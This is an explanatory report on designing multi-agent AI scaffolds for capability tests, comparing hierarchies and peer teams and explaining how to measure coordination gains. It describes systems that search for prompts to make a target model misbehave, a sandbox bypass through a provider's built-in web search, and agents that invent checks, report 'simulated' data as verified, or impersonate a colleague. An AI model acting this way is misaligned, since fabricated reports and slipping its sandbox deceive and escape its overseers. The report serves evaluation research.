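The scaffold also needs to notify the other agents when one of them reaches a limit. If a subagent stops halfway through a search and returns what it has, the parent may treat the results as complete. The Claude Agent SDK therefore marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent has reached its turn limit, and some of Inspect's multi-agent tools add a message that the agent exceeded a limit.

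A run usually ends when the lead agent submits an answer or the budget runs out. Leads sometimes decide that the team has finished while tasks are still open, a known problem with Claude Code's agent teams. A run can also fail to end because every agent is waiting for a message from another. A time limit on waiting prevents this deadlock.

Finally, the builder decides what counts as the team's result. On a search question, the lead should submit one answer, because five separate answers would give the team five guesses. In an attack on a practice network, evaluators can instead check the network, for example to see whether any agent has read a protected file. Inspect can also let agents continue after a wrong submission, which tells them that their answer was wrong.

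### The two scaffolds for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two scaffolds that make opposite choices on several of these points. Both give every agent a limit of 1 million tokens and the same basic tools. Agents get web search, page fetching, and code execution for search tasks, and a command line for programming tasks.

The first scaffold is a team of 5 or 10 peers that work at the same time. All of them see the full task description and have identical tools. One is the lead, which coordinates the team and submits the final answer if the task requires one. As in Chen's tutorial, each agent has one tool for sending messages and one for waiting. The software inserts each message after the recipient's next tool result. On programming tasks, each agent works in its own copy of the project and shares code through Git, a standard system for tracking and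 merging changes.

The second scaffold starts with only a lead agent, which can use the task tools and create subagents. The creation tool returns a confirmation immediately, so the lead can keep working while the subagent runs. Each subagent sees only the lead's instructions, not the original task. It has the task tools and the same two messaging tools as the peers, and can message any other agent, including the lead. When a subagent finishes, the software sends its final response to the lead as a message. The subagent then stays idle, keeping its history, until the lead wakes it with new instructions. The lead can also delete subagents and check whether each one is working, idle or terminated. It can create any number of subagents over a run, but the number running at once appears to be limited, since deleting one frees a slot. On search tasks, Anthropic grades only what the lead submits.

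Anthropic counts tokens across all the agents on a task. To estimate how long the task took, it converts each agent's tokens into seconds at fixed rates, adds the time that agent's tools ran, and uses the highest total. This excludes delays caused by busy servers, but it could also hide delays caused by the scaffold. If a lead works for ten minutes and then waits ten minutes for a subagent, the run takes twenty minutes, but the estimate is ten unless waiting counts as tool time.

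### One question in both scaffolds

Suppose five agents get an invented question whose answer is Milbrook: "Which town had a brass band that was founded by a pharmacist before 1900 and won a regional contest in the year its rehearsal hall burned down?"

In the peer team, all five agents read the question and start searching. The lead sends a message assigning each of the other four a topic: contest records, newspaper reports of fires, the history of pharmacies or the history of bands. Each recipient sees the message after its next tool result, when it has already chosen its own search. Because the agents run on the same model, they may all have chosen the same search.

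The contest agent finds a list of 14 winning bands and sends it to everyone. The fire agent then finds a report of a fire in Milbrook in 1894. Because it has the whole question and the list, it notices that Milbrook's band won that year. It tells the lead that only the founder remains to be confirmed. The lead asks the pharmacy agent to check and then calls the waiting tool. The pharmacy agent replies that a pharmacist founded the band in 1881. The reply ends the wait, and the lead submits Milbrook.

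Each of these steps can fail. If the fire agent reads its report before the contest list arrives, it may dismiss Milbrook as one fire among many. The lead may submit another plausible town while the message about Milbrook is on its way, because a message cannot interrupt an answer the lead is already writing. If the lead waits for the pharmacy agent while the pharmacy agent waits for clearer instructions, both are stuck until a third agent writes to one of them. Mistakes also spread quickly, so if the contest agent leaves Milbrook off its list, the whole team may rule the town out.

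In the other scaffold, only the lead reads the question. It creates four subagents with the same specialities and starts searching too. It tells the fire subagent to find rehearsal halls that burned down before 1900. The subagent finds eleven fires, reports the three best documented and goes idle. Milbrook is not one of the three, and the subagent has no reason to mention it because it has no information about the contest. The contest subagent then reports its 14 towns, and none of them matches the three fires.

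The lead resumes the fire subagent and queries it for any of the 14 towns that had a fire in the year its band won. The subagent still has its earlier results and returns Milbrook. The lead then queries the pharmacy subagent about the founder, receives the same reply as before and submits the right town.

This run succeeds only because the lead asks a second time. A lead that treated the first report as complete would have given up or guessed. If the lead writes "chemist" instead of "pharmacist" in its instructions, a subagent may use its whole budget searching for scientists. The subagent cannot notice the mistake because it has never seen the question, though any member of the peer team could have. Subagents can write to one another, but an agent that knows only its own part of a task has trouble judging what would interest the others. The lead must also read every report within its own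 limit of 1 million tokens.

In a multi-agent red team, one agent might find a password that works on only one machine in the network. That agent may not know which machine it works on, and the agent working on that machine may not know that anyone is looking for passwords.

### Comparing the layouts

The two scaffolds are versions of a hierarchy and a peer team. A builder can also use a shared forum, like the one 45 agents used in the Anthropic experiment described earlier to look for software vulnerabilities, or a pipeline, a fixed sequence of stages.

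| Layout | Who divides the work | What an agent reads | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | The orchestrator | Its own instructions; the orchestrator reads the reports | A poor instruction or summary misleads the team |
| Peer team | The members, often with a lead | The full task and the messages sent to it | Agents duplicate work or hear news too late |
| Shared forum | Each agent, after reading the posts | The task and the posts it opens | Reading is costly, and useful posts get buried |
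| Fixed pipeline | The programmer | The task or the output of earlier stages | Later stages inherit an early mistake |

Real scaffolds often mix these. Opus 5's peer team has a lead, and the subagents in its hierarchy can write to one another.

The layouts also differ in how many tokens the agents read. Suppose five agents take 20 turns each, every turn adds 1,000 tokens, and an agent rereads its whole history before each turn. If the agents keep separate histories, each one reads 190,000 tokens, or 950,000 for the team. If they all share one group chat, the history grows to 100 turns and the team reads 4.95 million tokens, about five times as many. A team of $n$ agents reads roughly $n$ times as much with a shared conversation as with separate histories. Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the text still takes up space in each agent's context window.

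A hierarchy probably suits work that splits into independent parts, such as scanning 50 machines. Peers or a forum are more promising when one discovery, such as a stolen administrator password, should change every agent's plans. A pipeline is the cheapest to run and the easiest to repeat, but the evaluator writes the agents' plan in advance.

### What existing frameworks supply

Evaluators rarely have to write all this from scratch. UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, a guide to Inspect, describes three ways to combine agents. In a handoff, one agent passes control to another, which sees the conversation so far and adds to it. The builder can filter out earlier tool calls so the second agent doesn't try to use tools it lacks. An agent can also serve as a tool for another agent, receiving one piece of text and returning its last message. Finally, a programmer can write a workflow that runs a planner,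 a searcher and a writer in sequence, or some of them in parallel.

None of these three is a peer team. UK AISI's *Custom Agents* explains that an agent's state in Inspect consists only of its conversation and its last output, so evaluators who want mailboxes or a forum have to build them and decide where to store the messages. Add-ons fill some gaps. For example, *multiagent-inspect* gives an agent a tool for asking a subagent afterwards what it did, which would have helped the lead that received only three of eleven fires.

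UK AISI advises builders to start with a simple single agent, improve its prompts and tools, and only then try several agents, because multi-agent designs often do no better. It saw no difference between a simple agent, its own orchestrator and Claude Code on the fairly short tasks in Cybench (hacking challenges) and Terminal Bench 2.0 (computer tasks). The advice suits anyone who just wants a high score, but an evaluator who wants to know what a team could do still has to build the team, and also needs the single agent for comparison.

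Microsoft's newer product, Agent Framework, carries over ideas from AutoGen. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), five orchestration patterns are now stable. Agents can work one after another, work in parallel, hand control to each other, share a group chat, or follow a manager that is given a goal and a set of specialists and decides how the team should work. The manager pattern, which Microsoft calls "magentic", is the closest of the five to Opus 5's subagent scaffold.

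LangChain's Deep Agents builds on LangGraph, the company's library for agent workflows, and adds a to-do list, a file system and subagents. LangChain also supports subagents that run in the background on another server, and the main agent can monitor them and send them updates. Builders can set rules for which files and folders an agent may read or change.

Claude Code's agent teams come closest to the peer team, with named members, direct messages and a shared task list, but Anthropic restricts them to interactive sessions. In an automated run, including any run through the Claude Agent SDK, an agent that would have been a teammate becomes an ordinary subagent. An evaluator who switches teams on for automated runs would therefore be testing a hierarchy. Named subagents can still message each other, so a builder could use them to recreate part of a peer team.

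### What evaluators have to add

General frameworks are built for ordinary work, and a test has several additional requirements. One is a log for each agent that records what it received as well as what it sent, because the sender's transcript can look normal even if a message was never delivered. The Claude Agent SDK stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file. Inspect can run outside products such as Claude Code inside an evaluation by routing their model requests through its own software. It can then label each request as coming from the main agent, a subagent or a background function such as compaction, although some requests stay unlabelled.

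Logs should also distinguish refusals from failures. When a subagent in Inspect's orchestrator refuses a request, the software retries up to three times by default. If the subagent still refuses, the software passes the refusal to the parent as the subagent's result. Without a flag in the log, an evaluator could mistake the refusal for poor coordination.

The agents need sandboxes, closed environments in which they can run code without touching real systems. Inspect supports several types, including Docker containers. The builder must decide which parts of the sandbox the team members share, and must watch for ways around it. Some model providers offer a built-in web search that runs on the provider's servers, so an agent in a sealed container could still reach the internet through it. UK AISI therefore withholds this search from outside agents in sandboxes unless the evaluator allows it.

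A team and its baseline have to be scored by the same rules. If five separate agents pass whenever any one of them finds Milbrook, while the coordinated team may submit only one answer, the separate agents get five guesses to the team's one. For a search question, the baseline needs a rule for choosing a single answer, such as a majority vote. In a network attack, counting any success is fair for both, because a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

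The last addition is a switch that turns communication off. Removing the message tool is not enough if the agents share a folder, because they can leave notes for one another in it. If the prompt still tells them to consult their teammates, they may also waste tokens trying. The switches in existing products weren't designed for this purpose. With agent teams turned off in Claude Code, named subagents can still exchange messages. Deep Agents can run without subagents, but this leaves a single agent, and an uncoordinated baseline needs several that work separately. Evaluators will usually have to build that baseline themselves, by giving each agent its own files and removing every mention of a team from its prompt.

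### Teams of stronger and weaker models

The agents in a team can run on different models. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, Anthropic tested mixed teams on an internal set of difficult search problems. The orchestrator could only start subagents, which worked in parallel and had tools for searching the web and fetching pages. To succeed, the orchestrator had to divide the problem, write clear instructions and reconcile any conflicting reports.

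| Orchestrator | Subagents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, working alone with no subagents | None | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

Haiku is the smallest and cheapest of the three models, and Opus is the most capable. On these problems, the choice of orchestrator mattered more than the choice of subagents. With Sonnet subagents, replacing a Sonnet orchestrator with Opus raised the score by 18.9 points. With Opus as the orchestrator, replacing Haiku subagents with Opus raised it by only 5.3 points. Haiku subagents scored slightly higher than Sonnet ones, but the 1.6-point difference may be chance.

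The 12-point gain over the single agent from adding Haiku subagents is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tokens each arrangement used. Several subagents searching in parallel probably read far more than one agent could, so some of the gain may come from the extra reading and not from the division of labour. Search also suits weaker models unusually well, because much of it is reading pages that turn out to be irrelevant. A subagent that has to write a working exploit may need to be a strong model.

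Teams that mix models still matter for estimating threats, because an attacker who can't afford ten copies of the best model may be able to afford one copy and nine cheaper helpers. Inspect lets evaluators choose a model for each type of subagent. UK AISI suggests a cheaper model for gathering information, which it expects to be the most frequent job, and gives the example of a reviewer that uses a stronger model to check the other agents' work. Evaluators who test only teams of identical agents may overestimate what a given level of performance costs.

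### Searching for a team structure automatically

A builder can combine roles, message routes and models into more teams than anyone could test by hand, so researchers have begun to let a model make some of these choices. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that redesigns a team while the team is working. The team red-teams another AI model by searching for prompts that make it misbehave. The system's way of representing and repairing a workflow could also apply to other kinds of team.

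The system describes a team as a graph. Each node is an agent with a responsibility, an instruction and named slots for its inputs. Arrows between nodes set the order in which the agents run. A separate list of "bindings" specifies which piece of text goes into each slot, because running one agent after another doesn't guarantee that the second reads what the first wrote.

After each pass through the graph, a controller model reviews what happened and then keeps the workflow as it is, refines the agents' instructions, restructures the team, or locks the workflow so that later passes run without further editing. Restructuring includes adding or removing agents and changing which agents receive what. Before a change takes effect, ordinary software checks that the new graph is valid, for example that no agent depends on the output of one that runs after it.

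The controller can make these decisions because the system records what every agent received. In one of the paper's examples, agent B writes a useful review, but agent C prepares the final text without seeing it. The result alone would show only that the attempt failed. The record shows that the review was missing from C's inputs, so the controller adds an arrow from B to C and a binding that delivers the review on the next pass. The fire subagent's missing report about Milbrook is a similar fault, but that information was lost in an agent's summary, so a record of inputs and outputs would reveal the fault less directly.

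Redesigning a team also uses tokens, so Xing and colleagues count every model call made during a case:

$$T = \sum_{c} \left(t_c^{\text{in}} + t_c^{\text{out}}\right)$$

Here $t_c^{\text{in}}$ and $t_c^{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens for call $c$. The sum includes failed calls and counts text again each time a model rereads it. In the main test, a case used 3.35 million tokens on average. The agents used 2.52 million of these and the controller used 0.65 million. The model under attack used only 0.11 million, so an evaluator who measured effort by the number of requests to the target would miss nearly all of the token use.

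*EvoSynth*, an earlier system that searches for attack programs, used 5.20 million tokens per case under the same conditions. Across six combinations of models, the new system used about 36% to 37% fewer tokens than *EvoSynth*. Some of the saving came from the option to lock the workflow and stop redesigning it. Without that option, the average rose from 3.35 to 4.25 million tokens. It rose to 4.40 million when the controller had access only to the results and not to the record of what each agent had received.

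Average token use can be misleading because a method that gives up easily uses few tokens. The researchers therefore also compared the tokens needed to reach a fixed success rate. The new system needed 2.40 million per case, and the most efficient rival that reached the same rate needed 3.30 million. A simple method that keeps refining one prompt averaged 2.45 million but never reached that rate.

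These figures leave out the cost of training the controller and of developing the rival systems. To train the controller, the researchers compared up to four decisions for each of up to 512 training objectives and ran the rest of the case five times after each decision, for a total of up to about 10,000 partial runs. Training on this scale is feasible when a case ends within a few million tokens and another model can grade the result immediately. An attack on a large practice network can use tens of millions of tokens in a single run, so evaluators would have far fewer results to learn a good team structure from.

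## What keeps a team of agents working together over hours or days?

A team that works well together for twenty minutes can stop cooperating over a longer run. Anthropic saw this when Claude agents tried to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In several early attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. After the researchers moved the work to a platform that kept a map of the whole proof, dozens of agents finished the rewrite in 11 days.

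Two other projects show in more detail what kept a team going. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini (2026) had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000, and the result could compile Linux. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 agents reproduce the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours.

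Google (2026) describes Teamwork, a framework for agents that work together over hours or days. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a working prototype of an operating system. These teams weren't attacking anything, but a red team that spends days inside a practice network would face many of the same problems.

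### Full context windows and forgotten decisions

An agent that works for days fills its context window many times. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the software compacts the history to a 5,000-token summary whenever it reaches 150,000 tokens. In 1,500 steps, the agent goes through ten compactions. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular decision, such as staying away from a monitored server, the decision has about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. If ten agents each have to remember it, and their summaries fail independently, the chance that every agent still remembers it is below 1%.

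The agent usually can't tell what it has lost, because a summary doesn't list what it leaves out. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes compaction summaries among the behaviours a prompt may need to adjust, so a red team's prompt could require every summary to keep passwords, machine names and failed attempts.

Written notes are safer, because a file stays outside the context window and any agent can reread its exact words. Carlini used a short script that ran each agent until it finished a task, then started a new session in a fresh container with the project's files but none of the earlier conversation. He told the agents to keep detailed progress files, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a running list of failed approaches. Without such a list, a fresh agent is likely to try the same things again.

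With this method, every new session takes time to work out where the project stands. The method works only if the files are short enough to read. Carlini's tests therefore printed a few lines and sent the rest to a log, which put the word "ERROR" and the reason on one line so that an agent could find errors by searching.

### Duplicated work

Agents often duplicate work because their instructions are unclear. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, a German article about Anthropic's research agents, reports that subagents repeated one another's searches unless the lead gave them clear goals and limits. A lead that can write careful instructions for five subagents could hardly do the same for 999.

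Larger teams therefore use a task board where agents claim work for themselves, like the shared list in Claude Code's agent teams. In Carlini's version, an agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder, and deleted the file when it finished. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose a different task.

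An agent has to check that a task on the board is free and claim it in a single step. Otherwise, another agent can claim the same task between the check and the claim. Martin and colleagues gave their 1,000 agents a SQL database partly for this reason. Its transactions combine several reads and writes into one indivisible step and can handle many agents writing at once. A board also needs a rule for claims held by crashed agents, or those tasks will stay blocked.

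Prove2Me, the platform that rescued Anthropic's first Fermat project, also tracks dependencies between tasks. It links each mathematical statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, describes this as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. In a network attack, "copy the files from the server" would similarly depend on "find a password for the server".

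A board is little help unless the work is split into tasks that agents can do separately. Carlini's agents made good progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, and the team was no more useful than a single agent.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he knew worked. A new test compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault involved that selection, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent got a different selection, so they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

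### Conflicting edits

When agents work in their own copies of a project, Git can automatically merge their changes to different parts of a file. If two agents change the same lines, Git reports a conflict, which one of them must resolve. Carlini's agents often hit conflicts but could generally resolve them.

Changes can merge cleanly and still break the program. Near the end of the compiler project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that a change had to pass. Prove2Me reduced the problem by keeping statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent could rewrite a proof without touching the statement other agents relied on.

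A practice network gives attackers less protection. If one agent changes an administrator's password or crashes a server, its teammates lose access too, and Git cannot undo the damage. A red team could also require agents to claim a machine on the task board before changing anything on it.

### Agents that stop early or never stop

Agents may end an unattended run too soon by stopping to offer further help, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. Carlini's script dealt with this by starting another session whenever one ended. Martin and colleagues' software reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it to continue each time.

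Agents can also keep working without making progress. Carlini found that they had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests. He added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent got the same sample on every run, so it could recognise when it had broken something, but the sample differed between agents so that the team still covered everything.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rule that makes an agent re-examine its assumptions after, say, five turns without progress might have helped. A reminder to keep going would not have, because the agent believed it had already asked the right person.

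### Errors passed on as facts

In a team, one agent can build on another agent's guess. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the first error that led to it. In the runs where they could measure its position, the error typically appeared about 18% of the way through. In 25 runs, an agent had made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out.

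The teams often had the information they needed to recover. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the team chose a new action but kept the false belief that had led to the old one.

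A separate checker could help, but it needs to look at the evidence itself. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker with access to the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of their 95 runs. Going back to a saved state would have been enough in only 35, mostly because the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions again.

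These are estimates, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the teams with the remedies in place. Claude did the annotation, and its labels for most of the categories were not compared with those of human annotators. Humans had labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. The two need not match exactly, because an early error can lead to the decisive one.

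Lean gave the Fermat teams an unusually good way to check their work. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an agent can build on a teammate's result without trusting the teammate. A red team can test some claims, such as whether a password works, but it cannot easily test others, such as whether anyone is watching a server. Notes that give the source of each claim would at least let other agents separate what a teammate observed from what it assumed.

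### How 1,000 agents reorganised themselves

Martin and colleagues wanted to know whether a team could reproduce the Fermat proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing it. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine and Git branch. All of them could reach the shared database and had to decide how to use it.

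The Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how a lead organized a team of agents. In the first ten minutes, the lead created five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement to be proved. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The lead then shelved 47 that helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes.

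When the team returned to the harder statements, the helpers gradually began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for the lead. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. The lead eventually put about 750 helpers on it. They split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it 18 minutes before the run ended.

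The new team used a third as many output tokens as the first project and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But it had a newer model and started with 59 intermediate goals, the relevant definitions and 47 proved results from the first project, so the comparison doesn't show that Prove2Me was unnecessary. It does show that a capable model can build its own task board from general tools. Evaluators who give a team a database and no instructions for organising it may therefore get a better idea of what the agents could manage alone.

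### The game-building experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic tested teams on a project without such a helpful checker. It asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game played in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Each swarm ran for 12 hours on one of five models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

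The researchers also tried three prompts. The basic one told agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players.

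That is weak evidence that organisation doesn't matter. If every game is bad, we can't learn much about which prompt is better by comparing the games. The prompts also changed only what the agents read at the start, while their tools for sharing and merging work stayed the same.

Anthropic used two measures of how the agents worked together. One was the merge rate, the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared project) that the swarm merged.

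The other measure, code sharing, captures how far an agent works on files that others also write. Let $p_{if}$ be the proportion of file $f$ that agent $i$ wrote. The proportion written by others is $1-p_{if}$, and the agent's score is an average of this over its files, with more weight on files it wrote more of:

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_f p_{if}(1-p_{if})}{\sum_f p_{if}}$$

An agent that writes all of its files alone scores 0. One that writes half of each of two files scores 0.5, and one that writes a tenth of each of five files scores 0.9. An agent that writes one whole file and a tenth of another scores only about 0.08, so a small edit to a teammate's file barely raises the score. The swarm's score is the median across its agents.

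A high merge rate can mean that the agents coordinated well or that they avoided one another. If 80 agents each write their own file and never open anyone else's, their changes cannot conflict, so the merge rate can reach 100% with no code sharing.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did badly at merging, especially in large swarms. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and left most of them unmerged. Their agents worked on the same files, but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

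Agents may share little code because a good plan has divided the program into parts they can write separately, as Prove2Me did with proofs. To tell sensible division from avoidance, evaluators would also need to check whether the parts work together. In a network attack, they could check how often an agent used a password or a route into a machine that a teammate had found.

### Identical agents make identical choices

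Agents that share a model, a prompt and a scaffold tend to do the same thing. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same branch name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

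In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Extra agents add much less when they make the same choices. Suppose 30 agents each choose one of 30 machines to attack. With a claims board, they cover all 30. If they choose independently at random, they cover about 19 on average. If 18 of them choose the same machine, the team can cover at most 13.

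Builders can also give agents different starting points, as Carlini did when he gave each agent its own sample of tests. Another option is to mix models. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that teams of identical agents more often failed to recover from errors than mixed teams did, but had fewer communication failures.

### Pooling private facts

A team can also fail because the member with the crucial fact doesn't share it, or because the others ignore it. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile" task, a design that psychologists use to study human groups. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then each voted for one. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one.

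Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so most of the groups' errors came from pooling the information rather than reasoning about it.

Telling agents to trust their teammates more could make them more likely to believe false reports. In a separate test, an agent had to choose a route using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from its contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Members of a red team need to take a lone report seriously and check it before everyone acts on it. One way to do this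 is to have each agent write down its private findings before the discussion and give a checker access to all of them.

### Classifying failures

The best-known list of these problems comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They studied 150 transcripts closely with expert annotators and identified 14 types of failure, a taxonomy they called MAST. The types fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Examples include repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification and stopping too early. The annotators agreed well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks.

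The models in that collection, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, so its failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The categories are still used, but they describe symptoms rather than causes. Wang and colleagues found that "incorrect verification" applied to 44 of their 95 runs, and that those runs had five different kinds of cause, each of which would need a different fix. In 16 runs an agent had made a bad decision, in 16 it had invented something, and in six the task had been garbled in a handover.

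MAST is also of little use for studying collisions between agents that write to the same data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) searched 600 of the collection's transcripts for one type of collision and found none. The transcripts record conversations and tool calls, but these collisions occur when agents read and write shared data at the same time. A team of 1,000 agents sharing one database needs separate checks for these collisions.

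### Was it memory or task division?

When a red team fails after a long run, evaluators first need to rule out a breakdown in the software. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs of one system ended because the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Red teams probably have requests blocked more often, because their messages are about attacks. Runs can also fail because the hardware is overloaded. When Martin and colleagues put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

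If a team fails even though its software worked, the agents may have forgotten what they had learned or divided the work badly. We can't tell from Anthropic's switch to Prove2Me which problem stopped its early Fermat attempts, because the platform improved both memory and task division. Evaluators can separate the two problems by testing three versions of the scaffold with the same model, number of agents and total token budget. The first version has shared notes for findings and decisions but no task list, the second has a board that shows who is working on what but has no room for findings, and the third has both.

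| Scaffold | If memory was the problem | If task division was the problem | If the agents lack the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shared notes added | Improves | Little change | Little change |
| Task board added | Little change | Improves | Little change |
| Both added | Improves | Improves | Little change |

If only the last version improves, the team needed both. If none improves, lack of skill becomes a more likely explanation, but the budget may also be too small or the notes badly designed. Evaluators should also check the logs, because agents may use the notes to claim tasks, which would make the versions harder to compare.

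Ten full-length runs of each version would cost about $800,000 if each run cost as much as Carlini's compiler. A cheaper test is to restart a failed run from a point shortly before it went wrong. In one set of restarts, evaluators put the forgotten fact back into the agent's context. In another, they leave its memory alone and give each agent a different task. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes a related method, in which researchers train a model to find the source of a failure by replaying recorded runs with a change or deliberately inserting faults.

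The logs can help evaluators choose which restart to try first. An agent that repeats an attack it has already seen fail has probably forgotten the result, while five agents attacking the same machine at once suggest poor task division. Evaluators shouldn't rely only on a model to interpret the logs, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed team runs often finish without any error message and that different models acting as judges can disagree about the cause.

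Carlini's 16 agents already had progress files and a way to claim tasks when they ran into trouble with Linux. More notes would probably have changed little, since all 16 would still have been working on the same bug. They needed a different way to split the problem, and Carlini used GCC to provide one. In a red team, the equivalent might be a tool that lets agents test each stage of an attack separately, with working substitutes for the stages they haven't completed.

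## When does a coordinated team achieve more than separate agents?

A team can stay organised for days and still achieve no more than its members would have separately. An early example shows how hard it is to tell whether coordination helped. In June 2025, t3n reported that Anthropic's research system, a lead agent with subagents, had beaten a single agent by more than 90% in the company's own tests. Anthropic attributed most of that lead to the number of tokens used, which was about 15 times that of an ordinary chat. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed much of the gap.

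### Two baselines

Suppose a network has ten possible routes in, only one of them works, and trying a route uses 1 million tokens. A team of ten agents sharing 10 million tokens can try one route each, so it always gets in. If the ten agents work separately and each picks a route at random, the chance that at least one gets in is 65%. But a single agent with all 10 million tokens also always gets in, because it can try the routes one after another, so the team's only advantage over it is speed.

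Suppose the single agent loses track of its history after three routes and starts repeating them. It then gets in only 30% of the time, and the team leads it by 70 points. Half of that lead does not come from coordination, because ten separate agents with short histories would get in 65% of the time without exchanging messages.

Evaluators therefore need both baselines. For a team of $n$ agents with a total budget of $B$ tokens, the coordination gain is

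$$G = S_{\text{team}}(B) - \max\{\,S_{\text{one}}(B),\; S_{\text{separate}}(n, B/n)\,\}$$

where each $S$ is a success rate. In the first case $G$ is zero, and in the second it is 35 points. A time limit can change the answer. If defenders would respond before anyone could try a second route, the single agent succeeds 10% of the time and $G$ is 35 points even if its memory is perfect.

Published comparisons often lack one or both baselines. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's lead over a single run into two parts:

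$$p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{single}} = [\,p_{\text{team}} - f(B)\,] + [\,f(B) - p_{\text{single}}\,]$$

Here $f(B)$ is the best score that agents could reach on the team's budget without communicating. The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of a larger budget. Nobody can measure $f(B)$ exactly, because that would mean trying every possible method. Any baseline that stays within the budget gives a lower bound on $f(B)$, and so an upper bound on the effect of coordination.

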